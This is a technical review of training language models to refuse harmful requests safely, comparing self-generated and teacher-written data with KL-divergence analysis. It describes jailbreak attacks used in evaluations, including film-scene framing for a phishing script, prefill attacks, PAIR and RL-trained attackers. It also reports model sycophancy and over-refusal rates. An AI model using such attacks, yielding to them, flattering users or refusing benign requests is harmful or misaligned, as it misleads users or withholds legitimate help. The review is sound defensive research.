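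The basic procedure is older than reasoning models. Askell and colleagues introduced context distillation, which trains a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. *Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used a version of this for safety. Meta put a line such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" before a request, then removed the line and fine-tuned the model on the safer responses it had produced. Meta used a reward model trained to score safety to select the examples for this treatment.

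Azarbal and colleagues (2025) call the general form recontextualization. A model responds to one prompt and is then trained to give the same response to a different prompt. Their first prompt discourages misbehaviour and their second permits it, so the model learns to behave well even when it is allowed not to. Bias-augmented consistency training has the same structure, with a clean prompt first and a wrapped one second.

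### Filtering without steering

Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B became slightly less safe when trained on safe responses it had produced without the instruction. They sampled five responses to each prompt, kept the prompt only if all five were safe, and used one of the five as the target. The model's safety score is an average of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate, so lower is better. It went from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after, while ThinkSafe brought it down to 4.5%.

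The strict rule tends to keep prompts the model already handles well and discard the ones that matter most for training. If the model responds safely to a prompt with probability α, all five samples are safe with probability α⁵. A prompt that the model handles safely 99% of the time therefore has a 95% chance of staying in the dataset, while one that it handles safely half the time has a 3% chance.

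A looser rule would keep a prompt if at least one of the five responses was safe, and train on that response. With α = 0.5, this would retain 97% of the prompts. Lee and colleagues don't report testing this rule, so their result shows that the all-five rule fails, but not that steering is necessary. Steering is most useful for requests with a much lower α. At α = 0.01, even the looser rule would lose 95% of prompts, and a developer would need about 100 samples on average to find one safe response.

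A steered model can also fail to refuse. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) used the ThinkSafe recipe to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. One steered attempt per prompt left 19.9% of about 40,000 harmful prompts without an accepted refusal, compared with the 0.2% that Lee and colleagues lost with the same model. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because *Safety for Whom?* required a refusal, not just a safe response, and a model may be less likely to refuse to write a persuasive speech than a bomb recipe. Retrying the failed prompts with progressively stronger instructions reduced the share without an accepted refusal to 0.2%.

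### What becoming safe costs in KL divergence

Stronger instructions recover more prompts, but they can also make the responses less like what the model would write by itself. Lee and colleagues analyse this trade-off with KL divergence. Call the original model's distribution of responses p, and let α be the share of its responses that the filter accepts. Removing the rejected responses and scaling up the rest gives a new distribution, p⁺. For any distribution r that contains only accepted responses,

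KL(r‖p) = −log α + KL(r‖p⁺).

The same relation, with "correct" in place of "safe", explains why reinforcement learning stays close to the original model. It holds because p equals α times p⁺ on every accepted response.

Removing the unsafe responses makes the first term, −log α, unavoidable. The second term is extra, and we can reduce it to zero only by choosing r = p⁺.

Suppose a model responds to a harmful request in four ways. It complies half the time. Otherwise it gives a brief refusal (probability 0.3), a refusal with an explanation (0.15) or a long refusal that lists the possible harms (0.05). Then α = 0.5, and the smallest possible divergence is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats, the unit for KL with natural logarithms. Here are four sets of safe targets for this request:

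| Source of targets | Brief refusal | With explanation | Long list of harms | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own safe responses | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| The model with a mild instruction | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.47 |
| The model with a strong instruction | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 2.69 |
| An outside teacher | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 2.07 |

The teacher's refusals incur a penalty of 2.07 nats, of which 1.37 are avoidable. They are at least as safe as the model's own refusals, but most take a form that the model rarely produces.

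Steering also distorts the targets, because a real instruction is unlikely to raise the probability of every refusal equally. An instruction that doubled the probability of all three refusals would eliminate the harmful answer without changing their proportions, and the distance from the original model would stay at 0.69. But an instruction that describes the prompt as harmful will probably favour refusals that dwell on harm, and in the table a strong instruction of this kind moves the model further from its original distribution than the teacher does. *EOPSA* (2026), which describes a later method, also reports that refusal guidelines in a model's prompt cause severe shifts in style.

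ThinkSafe's theoretical advantage over a teacher is therefore conditional. Let λ be the share of harmful prompts, G_b and G_h the teacher's average excess on benign and harmful prompts, and H the average excess from steering. Then

average KL with teacher − average KL with ThinkSafe = (1 − λ)G_b + λ(G_h − H).

ThinkSafe doesn't steer the model on benign prompts, so it has no excess on them, which can make up for heavy distortion on harmful ones. With the strong instruction above, ThinkSafe's excess on harmful prompts (H) is 2.00 nats and the teacher's (G_h) is 1.37. If 45% of prompts are harmful, as in SafeChain, and the teacher's excess on benign prompts is 1 nat, ThinkSafe's targets are 0.27 nats closer on average. But if the teacher writes benign answers much as the student does, the teacher's targets are closer.

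Lee and colleagues also prove an upper limit on H that depends on how unevenly the instruction changes the probabilities of the safe responses. A high acceptance rate alone therefore doesn't establish that the distortion is small. For benign prompts, they show that filtering can change the targets' average score on any measure from 0 to 1, such as correctness, by at most the share of responses rejected, which was 0.7% for Qwen3-8B. This guarantee covers only the targets, and the trained model may still differ from them.

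The researchers measured perplexity but did not estimate G or H for real models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, and it is lower for text the model predicts better. ThinkSafe's safety data had a perplexity of 1.55 under the untrained Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 7.35 for STAR-1, a dataset written by DeepSeek-R1. The model therefore gave a typical token a probability of about 0.65 in its own refusals and 0.14 in DeepSeek-R1's.

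This suggests that steering did not greatly distort the model's style, since the model still found the text predictable. But perplexity depends on how varied the text is as well as how closely it matches the model's distribution. Lee and colleagues sampled at a setting that favours likely tokens, which lowers the perplexity of self-generated text. An average over thousands of tokens can also hide high perplexity on the few tokens where the model turns from complying to refusing. Those tokens should be unlikely under the model, because otherwise it would have little to learn from them.

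### The teacher-written datasets

Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with several methods, including three that use responses from an outside teacher. The first was SafeChain with its original responses. Jiang and colleagues built SafeChain by generating five responses to each of 50,000 prompts with a 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. They kept a prompt only if Llama-Guard classified all five responses as safe, then chose one response at random, which left 40,000 examples. This filter removed 31% of the plain harmful prompts but only 12% of the benign ones, so the finished dataset underrepresents requests that the teacher handled badly.

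Jiang and colleagues also trained models on GPT-3.5's answers to the same prompts, in effect testing old targets on new reasoning models. The 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model then gave safe responses to 95.2% of StrongReject requests, compared with 53.4% after training on SafeChain. But its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, whereas it was 39.6% after training on SafeChain. GPT-3.5 was a weaker model and didn't write long chains of thought, so the loss could come from worse answers, a different format or both.

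*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is much smaller and follows explicit guidelines. The researchers sorted about 41,000 harmful requests into eight categories and wrote guidelines for each category, drawing on the published usage rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. For each request, DeepSeek-R1 read the relevant guidelines and wrote a chain of thought and an answer. GPT-4o then scored each response for safety, use of the right rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 responses got full marks on all three, and the researchers selected a varied set of 1,000 from these. Because the reasoning refers to rules from 2025, STAR-1 is also exposed to specification staleness.

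SafeKey, the third method, trains on STAR-1's data with two extra objectives. One trains the model's activations to indicate whether a request is safe. The other hides the request and trains the model to predict the first sentence after the restatement of that request, where the model usually either raises a safety concern or starts to comply.

### ThinkSafe against teacher data

The first number in each cell below is the safety score, where lower is better. It averages the harmful response rates on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak with the refusal rate on safe XSTest prompts. The second number is the average accuracy on four reasoning tests: AIME 2024, MATH-500, GPQA and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Both numbers are percentages.

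| Model | Untrained | SafeChain | STAR-1 | SafeKey | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 45.3 / 42.0 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 | 30.7 / 62.7 | 17.4 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 17.3 / 75.9 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 17.3 / 78.9 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
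| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 / 53.8 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 45.8 / 51.9 | 42.2 / 57.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 / 69.2 | 38.0 / 69.3 | 38.0 / 68.2 | 33.0 / 67.9 | 29.5 / 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 20.9 / 62.9 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

ThinkSafe had the best safety score on six of the seven models and never lowered reasoning accuracy by more than a point. Training on teacher data lowered it in 14 of 21 cases, by up to 5.1 points. In one of ThinkSafe's best results, Qwen3-4B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 38.21% to 9.63%, while its reasoning accuracy rose from 74.47% to 77.18%. Small gains in reasoning may be noise, however, because AIME has only 30 problems but counts for a quarter of the average. It accounts for about half of Qwen3-4B's improvement and most of R1-Distill-1.5B's.

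R1-Distill-8B is the clearest exception. STAR-1 made it safer than ThinkSafe did, and the safety score understates the difference because it includes over-refusal. On the three harmfulness tests, the average harmfulness rate was 14.1% with STAR-1 and 24.9% with ThinkSafe. But STAR-1 also made the model refuse 12.0% of safe XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% for ThinkSafe, and lowered its reasoning accuracy by about three points.

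On Qwen3-8B, all three sets of teacher data raised reasoning accuracy slightly more than ThinkSafe did. Most of that gain came from GPQA, and without it the gain shrinks to about one point. Every method that Lee and colleagues tried added at least seven points on GPQA, even DirectRefusal, which trains on a thousand short refusals. Those refusals probably didn't teach the model science, so the training may have changed how the model finishes or formats its answers.

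The fairest comparison is between ThinkSafe and SafeChain, which used the same prompts, nearly the same number of examples and the same training settings. ThinkSafe was safer on all seven models and had higher reasoning accuracy on six. In further tests, it lowered the safety score, where lower is safer, from 17.4% to 3.0% for Qwen3-14B and from 19.7% to 5.6% for Qwen3-32B, with almost no change in reasoning. SafeChain reduced both models' reasoning accuracy by about three points.

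Training on SafeChain made the larger Qwen3 models much less safe, even though a classifier had approved every response in the dataset. Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on StrongReject rose from 4.5% to 39.0%, and Qwen3-32B's rose from 5.1% to 46.7%. Jiang and colleagues measured the teacher's rate at between 40% and 45%. The students may have learned the teacher's tendency to engage with harmful requests, which the filter could not remove because it checked responses one by one. If so, SafeChain made the students less safe partly because the teacher was less safe than they were.

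The comparison with STAR-1 and SafeKey is less even. Lee and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples for five passes with each of these methods and on about 40,000 examples for three passes with ThinkSafe, so ThinkSafe had roughly 24 times as many updates. They also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, whereas Wang and colleagues updated all the weights. In Wang and colleagues' tests, STAR-1 raised R1-Distill-1.5B's share of safe responses on StrongReject from 18.2% to 93.3%. When Lee and colleagues trained the model on the same data, it still gave harmful responses to 77.0% of the requests, and even with ThinkSafe it did so for 74.1%.

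STAR-1 therefore seems undertrained in the table, at least on the smallest R1-Distill model. Wang and colleagues also report that full training, which updates all the weights, lowers scores on five reasoning tests by only 1.1 points on average, though by 3.0 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Fu and colleagues found that ThinkSafe also improves with full training, so using it for both methods might not reverse the ranking.

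The amount of training data can also matter. SafePath, which teaches a model to begin its reasoning with a safety reminder, originally used 400 examples. When Lee and colleagues gave it the larger set of prompts used for ThinkSafe, its safety score on Qwen3-8B improved from 20.7% to 11.5% (lower is safer). ThinkSafe scored 4.5%, so the larger dataset closed more than half of the gap.

### Exchanging data between models of similar size

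A large teacher usually differs from its student in both ability and style. To reduce the difference in size, Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B on responses that the other model had written with refusal steering. Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy. R1-Distill-1.5B became safer by 14.3 points but also got worse at reasoning. Both models also lost reasoning ability in a swap between Qwen3-8B and the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model.

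These results suggest that training on another model's responses does damage partly because the responses are different, and not only because they are worse. Qwen3-1.7B had a reasoning accuracy of 64.9%, against 53.8% for the model it copied, and a drop of 22.6 points would leave it at about 42%. Imitating a weaker model should pull a student's accuracy down towards that model's level, but not below it.

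The result in the opposite direction is even harder to explain by response quality. R1-Distill-1.5B lost ability when trained on the better reasoner's responses, but training on its own did no harm. Answers from a stronger model can evidently damage a student of about the same size. This fits the earlier evidence from reworded safety examples and from the chemistry answers that GPT-4o wrote.

The swap does not show which difference between the two families matters. R1-Distill models normally omit the marker that opens the chain of thought, while Qwen3 models write it. If the researchers did not convert the format, some of the 22.6 points may come from the model no longer starting its reasoning properly. Length, vocabulary and ways of checking an answer could matter too. The experiment also does not rule out an effect of quality, because a better reasoner may still write worse answers to the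 ordinary requests in SafeChain, and the experiment did not compare good and poor responses from the same family.

The format of training targets can harm a model even when it writes them itself. When Lee and colleagues removed the chains of thought from ThinkSafe's refusals but kept them in the benign responses, Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, a loss almost as large as in the swap. For R1-Distill-8B, the safety score worsened from 19.1% to 33.7% and reasoning accuracy fell by about three points. The researchers suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking destabilises a model's reasoning.

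Wang and colleagues found that whether safety training data should include reasoning depends on the student model. R1-Distill models trained on STAR-1 without its chains of thought were 18.5 points less safe on average than those trained on the full version. Ordinary chat models, which answer without a long chain of thought, were safer when trained on the version without reasoning. The same teacher wrote both versions, so a fixed ranking of the data by quality can't explain these opposite results.

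Larger teachers from the student's own family didn't reliably help either. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on steered responses from Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, and R1-Distill-1.5B on responses from its 7- and 8-billion-parameter relatives. They measured the change in each student's reasoning per point of safety gained. R1-Distill-1.5B had a better ratio when trained on its own responses than on the 8-billion-parameter teacher's. Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning fell whether it was trained on its own responses or a larger relative's.

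### The benign half of the data

Most of this evidence concerns refusals, but more than half of ThinkSafe's prompts are benign. López-Ávila and colleagues tested how much benign prompts contribute. When they trained Qwen3-8B only on its own refusals of political manipulation, after retrying the prompts that had failed, it refused 84.8% of such requests, up from 9.5%. Its average rate of unsafe responses on three general safety tests fell from 26.3% to 0.1%. But it also refused 74.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 2.0%, so training on its own targets had not stopped it from refusing too much.

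Adding 5,000 benign examples from SafeChain reduced the problem, and replacing SafeChain's answers with Qwen3-8B's own reduced it further. After training on refusals from a single steered attempt and SafeChain's benign answers, the model refused 15.2% of the safe XSTest prompts. With Qwen3-8B's own answers to nearly the same benign prompts, it refused 5.2%. In a second version of the experiment, which filled gaps in the refusal data with general-purpose refusals, the same replacement lowered the rate from 25.2% to 4.4%.

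In both versions, the model trained on its own benign answers gave slightly more unsafe responses. The researchers had also checked Qwen3-8B's answers, but not SafeChain's, for unwanted refusals, which may explain some of the reduction in over-refusal.

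## Why a model's own saved responses also become off-policy

ThinkSafe and bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) sample their targets once, from a frozen copy of the model, before fine-tuning starts. Every update then changes the model but not the responses, so later steps train it to imitate an earlier version of itself. A developer can avoid this by having the model write new responses during training, but generating them takes time.

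### How the model drifts away from its saved responses

Even a model that trains only on its own unfiltered responses will change. If it could train on every possible response in proportion to its probability p, the pushes on its weights would cancel out:

Σ p(response) · ∇ log p(response) = Σ ∇p(response) = ∇(1) = 0.

Fine-tuning on a response pushes the weights toward making that response more likely. Averaged over every response the model could give, weighted by probability, these pushes cancel, because probabilities always add up to 1 and no change in the weights can raise their sum. A real dataset holds only a few responses to each prompt, so the pushes do not quite cancel, and the first batch moves the model in a partly random direction. From the second batch on, the saved responses come from a slightly different model than the one being trained, and each further pass through the data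 repeats much the same pushes.

Filtering makes the drift larger. Suppose a model answers a question in four equally good wordings, each with a probability of 0.2, and gives a bad answer the rest of the time. The developer saves one good answer and trains on it repeatedly, until its wording has a probability of 0.92 and the other three wordings and the bad answer have 0.02 each. The KL divergence from the original model is then 1.54. Raising all four good wordings to 0.245 would make the bad answer just as rare, with a KL divergence of only 0.30. Sampling a new good answer each time comes closer to this even increase on average, because all four wordings are sampled. A single saved answer is more like the arbitrary digit labels in ParityMNIST, even though the model wrote it. A large dataset reduces the problem, since the saved answers to different prompts will happen to use different wordings.

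Saved responses also can't contain mistakes that the model starts making later. A model might learn from saved refusals to resist nine jailbreaks in ten, but still begin its response to the tenth with "Sure, here is". If no saved refusal contains those words, the model is never trained to recover after writing them. A fresh response from the current model would contain them, so training could correct the mistake.

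The developer can choose how often to sample. The table below assumes 6,400 prompts with one response each, batches of 64, and three passes through the data, for a total of 300 updates.

| When the model writes its responses | Responses generated | Greatest age of a response in use |
|---|---|---|
| Once, before training | 6,400 | 299 updates |
| At the start of each pass (epoch) | 19,200 | 99 updates |
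| At every step | 19,200 | 0 updates |

Sampling at every step needs no more responses than sampling at every epoch, but training has to pause while each batch is generated. Many methods that sample at every step also generate several responses to each prompt, which takes more compute.

### Forgetting under the three schedules

Chen and colleagues tested all three schedules on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models. They trained each model to follow instructions, answer MMLU questions, or solve Countdown puzzles, which involve combining given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average drop in accuracy on tasks outside the training data, including mathematics and two safety tests.

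For ordinary SFT, the answers came from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. For SFT on its own saved answers, each model wrote five answers to every prompt before training. The researchers removed the incorrect answers from both datasets and made two passes through the rest. For reinforcement learning (RL), they used GRPO, with the model writing new answers at every step. The table shows how many percentage points the two smallest models lost on other tasks.

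| Model and training task | SFT on the 70B model's answers | SFT on its own saved answers | RL on fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, instructions | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, instructions | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

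Training on the models' own saved answers caused less forgetting than training on the larger model's answers in three cases and more in the other three, including both MMLU runs. RL never caused a drop of more than 1.6 points. When a target was written therefore seems to matter more here than which model wrote it.

RL also differs from SFT in other ways, so the researchers removed some of those differences. GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without the penalty, models forgot about as little as before, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. The researchers also tried REINFORCE, a simpler form of RL that does not compare each answer with the others in its group. With REINFORCE, Llama-3.1-8B lost 7.7 points after instruction training and none after the other two tasks. With SFT, it lost 27.8 points after instruction training.

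REINFORCE also learned less, gaining 7.5 points on Countdown where GRPO gained 60.4, and a model that learns less should also forget less. But GRPO made its large gain without any loss elsewhere. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth reduced forgetting in SFT on saved answers, but the model did not reach the same accuracy on the new task even after ten passes.

The per-epoch schedule caused nearly as little forgetting as RL. At the start of each epoch, the current model wrote new answers, and the researchers ran ordinary SFT on the correct ones. They tested this on two Qwen models, using instruction-following tasks and MMLU. It matched or beat the accuracy of SFT on the 70B model's answers, and the researchers reported "mild to no forgetting". They had added rounds until the accuracy caught up, and this longer training could easily have caused more forgetting.

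SFT on answers saved from an earlier GRPO run also worked fairly well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. Shenfeld and colleagues found something similar when they trained a second model on the outputs of an RL-trained model. The answers may therefore not need to be strictly fresh, as long as they come from a model that has already made some of the same changes.

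Training on saved answers does not always cause severe forgetting. ThinkSafe, for example, had only a small effect on reasoning. Lee and colleagues trained with LoRA at a tenth of the learning rate Chen and colleagues used for their smallest models, which probably kept the model closer to where it started.

### The two-Gaussian account

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between SFT and RL with a toy model in which every possible response is a point on a line. The model's probabilities form two bell curves. The larger, centred at −3.5, holds 75% of the probability and represents existing knowledge, and the smaller is centred at 0.5. In the ideal model, the larger curve is at −3.0 and the smaller is at 3.5, where the new task lies. Training should move the smaller curve without disturbing the larger one.

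SFT minimises forward KL, so its examples come from the new task, around 3.5, where the model assigns very little probability. Training first stretches the small curve to reach these examples, then moves probability from the large curve to cover them better. RL minimises reverse KL on the model's own responses, which slides the small curve across and leaves the large one mostly intact.

The researchers stopped training when the overlap with the new task's curve had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1. By then, training with forward KL had reduced the overlap with the old task's curve by 0.12. A lower learning rate prevented this loss, but the model then failed to learn the new task.

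This result depends on the model having two curves. With only one, forward KL reduced the old overlap by 0.64 and reverse KL reduced it by 0.70, because the curve had to leave its old position to reach the new one. Even with two curves, reverse KL caused forgetting when the new task was farther away.

The toy model describes SFT on another model's answers better than SFT on a model's own saved answers, because its SFT examples come from a region the model barely covers. A model's saved answers come from regions it already covers, so random drift from training on a limited number of them seems a likelier explanation in that case.

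The distance result matters for safety because an unsafe model writes few refusals for training to reinforce. The on-policy safety methods avoid this problem by giving a frozen copy of the model a clean prompt or an instruction to refuse. The copy only has to score the responses that the model in training writes.

### On-policy consistency training

On-policy consistency training (OPCT), from Han and colleagues, uses the same pairs of clean and wrapped prompts as BCT. The student, which is the model in training, answers the wrapped prompt. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the clean prompt followed by the student's response, and each token receives the score

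δ = log p(token | wrapped prompt, student) − log p(token | clean prompt, teacher).

The probability in both terms also depends on the earlier tokens of the response. Suppose a jailbreak presents a request for a phishing script as a scene in a film. The student assigns "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and begins with it. The teacher, which receives only the plain request, assigns it 0.002. The score is ln(0.6/0.002) = 5.70, so training makes "Sure" less likely. Suppose the student begins with "I" instead, and the student assigns it 0.3 and the teacher 0.9. The score is then −1.10, so training makes "I" more likely. The average score over the student's responses is the reverse KL divergence.

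Han and colleagues first tested the method on sycophancy, with Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b. On average, the models picked the user's wrong suggestion 15.4% of the time before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after OPCT. After subtracting how often each model chose the same option without the suggestion, they found that the suggestion had an average effect of 9.7 percentage points before training, 5.5 after BCT and 2.4 after OPCT.

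OPCT also trained on more responses. For two of the models, BCT had one saved answer to each of 4,998 questions and reused those answers for all 14,222 wrapped versions of the questions. OPCT sampled four new responses to each wrapped prompt, for a total of about 57,000. The user's suggestions were always wrong, as in Irpan and colleagues' experiment, so the same doubt remains about what the models learned.

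BCT damaged gpt-oss-20b most, lowering its scores by 15 to 35 points on the three ability benchmarks, GPQA-Diamond, MATH-500 and IFEval. With OPCT instead, its scores stayed within about 7 points of the original model's. The saved data was part of the problem. Some of the saved responses had been cut off before the model finished reasoning, and an earlier version of the BCT model learned from them to skip reasoning altogether. The researchers removed such responses, but the final model still lost ability.

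For jailbreaks, Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench. Both methods stopped nearly all of a fixed set of new jailbreaks, so the researchers used RL to train a separate attacker against each model. Each attacker had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 requests it had not trained on. The paper's abstract and results section summarise this test differently, so the table gives the figures for each model. Each cell shows the percentage before training, after BCT and after OPCT.

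| Model | Requests on which an attack succeeded | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 / 16.9 / 0.0 | 40.9 / 39.4 / 43.4 | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 / 12.0 / 1.2 | 57.1 / 16.7 / 37.9 | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 / 0.0 / 0.0 | 62.6 / 3.5 / 57.6 | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

BCT's perfect defence of gpt-oss-20b means little, because the trained model could do little else. OPCT defended the same model equally well while lowering its MATH-500 score by only 2.2 points. With OPCT, however, Qwen3-8B lost 19.2 points on GPQA-Diamond and 21.6 on MATH-500. The MATH-500 loss was almost as large as with BCT. All three models also became worse at following instructions after OPCT.

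The training settings weaken this comparison. In the jailbreak runs, BCT used ten times OPCT's learning rate and made five to nine passes through its 100 examples. In Shah and colleagues' BCT runs, which also included ordinary prompts, MMLU scores stayed close to the originals. BCT therefore does not inevitably cause a collapse like that of gpt-oss-20b, and lower learning rates might have prevented much of that collapse. For the sycophancy runs, Han and colleagues list OPCT's learning rate as half of BCT's in one place and five times BCT's in another.

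The third experiment had the opposite imbalance. The teacher saw a safety fact, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, and the student had to learn to mention it unprompted when a parent asked for a recipe. OPCT beat SFT on two of three models and matched it on the third. OPCT's learning rate was ten times that of SFT for Qwen3-4B and gpt-oss-20b. Qwen3-4B still kept its scores on all three ability benchmarks, so a low learning rate can't be the whole reason OPCT preserves ability.

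### Why the first tokens matter

OPSA, the method of Fu and colleagues, applies the same idea to requests that a model would answer harmfully even without a jailbreak. To find where in a response the safety correction is needed, they first took 500 responses by Qwen3-0.6B to harmful prompts and compared the model's next-token probabilities with those of a copy instructed to refuse. The probabilities differed most in the first 10 tokens and much less after about 30. The difference was especially large at words that begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and at formatting that opens a document, such as "Title".

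SFT gives these positions no special weight. Suppose a saved refusal, including its reasoning, is 1,000 tokens long. If the model gives the first token a probability of 0.01, that token adds 4.6 to the loss. If it gives each of the other 999 a probability of 0.9, they add about 105 in total. The token that turns the response towards refusal therefore accounts for only about 4% of the loss.

With OPSA, the model writes a response at every step, and training reduces its divergence from the instructed copy at each token. Where the two already agree, there is little to correct. The copy is instructed to refuse harmful prompts and to help with benign ones without adding disclaimers. OPSA compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary, using an equal mix of forward and reverse KL, while OPCT scores only the tokens the model wrote.

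After training, the OPSA model was closer to the instructed copy than the ThinkSafe model was, especially in the first tokens. This is weak evidence that OPSA corrects the right tokens, because its training minimises the same divergence the researchers measured. The safety and reasoning tests are more informative.

Fu and colleagues used the same prompts for both methods and updated all the weights. The safety score below is 100 minus the average of three harmful-response rates and two over-refusal rates, so higher is better. The reasoning score is the average of five mathematics, science and programming tests. Each cell shows the score before training, after ThinkSafe and after OPSA.

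| Model | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8 / 82.7 / 88.2 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 / 89.9 / 92.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3 / 96.1 / 96.4 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8 / 69.2 / 78.1 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0 / 90.8 / 93.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

On average, OPSA scored 4.00 points higher than ThinkSafe on safety and 3.04 points higher on reasoning. The reasoning advantage shrinks to about 1.6 points without HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems on which OPSA led by 8.7 points. A safety tax remained on three of the five models, ranging from 0.3 points on R1-Distill-1.5B to 3.7 on Qwen3-0.6B.

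Updating all the weights may have caused some of the loss that OPSA avoided. ThinkSafe lowered Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning score by 7.4 points here, but by only 1.0 in Lee and colleagues' tests, which used LoRA and different benchmarks. LoRA also left the model much less safe, so it does not remove the trade-off between safety and reasoning.

OPSA's effect on over-refusal varied by model. Qwen3-0.6B refused 24.4% of benign WildJailbreak prompts with ThinkSafe and 7.6% with OPSA, but Qwen3-1.7B refused 7.6% with ThinkSafe and 20.8% with OPSA.

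The jailbreak results fit the explanation about first tokens fairly well. OPSA did best against prefill attacks, in which the attacker writes the start of the response. None of these attacks succeeded against Qwen3-1.7B or Qwen3-8B, and 3.6% succeeded against R1-Distill-1.5B, compared with 14.3% for ThinkSafe. A model that trains on its own responses will sometimes begin to comply during training, and the instructed copy then corrects it from that point, whereas ThinkSafe's filtered refusals contain few such beginnings.

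OPSA was less reliable against PAIR, in which another language model keeps revising the jailbreak after seeing each response. It did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models. On Qwen3-0.6B, 33.8% of PAIR attacks succeeded against OPSA and 25.8% against ThinkSafe. Learning to recover from a bad start may not help much when an attacker can disguise the request itself.

### Fresh responses or a better training signal?

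Besides using fresher responses, OPSA compares whole probability distributions, whereas SFT uses one target token at each position, and it adds reverse KL to the loss. On Qwen3-0.6B, OPSA had a safety score of 88.8 with forward KL alone, 88.5 with reverse KL alone and 88.2 with an equal mix. All three are well above the 82.7 of ThinkSafe, whose SFT loss also minimises forward KL, so the direction of the KL divergence can't explain the gain in safety. The experiment did not measure reasoning.

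The extra information in the full distributions could still explain the result. A saved response records only which token came next, while the instructed copy gives a probability for every possible token. To isolate the effect of freshness, researchers would need to train the model to match the copy's full probabilities on both saved and new responses.

The copy's instruction is another possible cause, because fresh responses are of little use if the copy that scores them hardly differs from the student. Fu and colleagues chose the instruction from 30 candidates, and before training it turned an unsafe response into a safe one for 54% to 78% of harmful prompts on three small models. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-0.6B, an instruction that succeeded on only 11% of prompts gave a safety score of 64.2, while the chosen one gave 84.4.

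A second comparison of OPSA and ThinkSafe, in *EOPSA*, confirms the gain in safety but not in reasoning. The safety column shows the average share of harmful requests that the model responded to safely. Each cell gives ThinkSafe's result first, then OPSA's.

| Model | Safe responses | Refusals of benign requests | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 79.5% / 88.7% | 2.6% / 10.6% | 60.3% / 59.9% |
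| Qwen3-4B | 93.0% / 96.7% | 2.8% / 6.4% | 74.1% / 73.6% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 70.4% / 93.4% | 4.2% / 12.6% | 64.8% / 65.7% |

OPSA was safer on all three models but refused two to four times as many benign requests. Its reasoning was slightly worse on both Qwen models and slightly better on the third, in each case by less than a point. This looks more like a stronger push towards refusal than a way to avoid the safety tax.

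### Correcting fewer tokens

Training on fresh responses can also correct tokens that don't affect safety, because the instructed copy differs from the student in style as well as in safety. *EOPSA* reports that about 8% of tokens account for 80% of the total divergence between the two. More than half of the divergence within that 8% comes from changes unrelated to safety, such as a different function word.

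The copy also becomes less useful as a response gets longer. If the student has already written several hundred tokens of a harmful answer, the copy often continues it despite being instructed to refuse. Its probabilities at that point may train the student to continue too. Sampling at every step keeps the responses current but does not guarantee good corrections.

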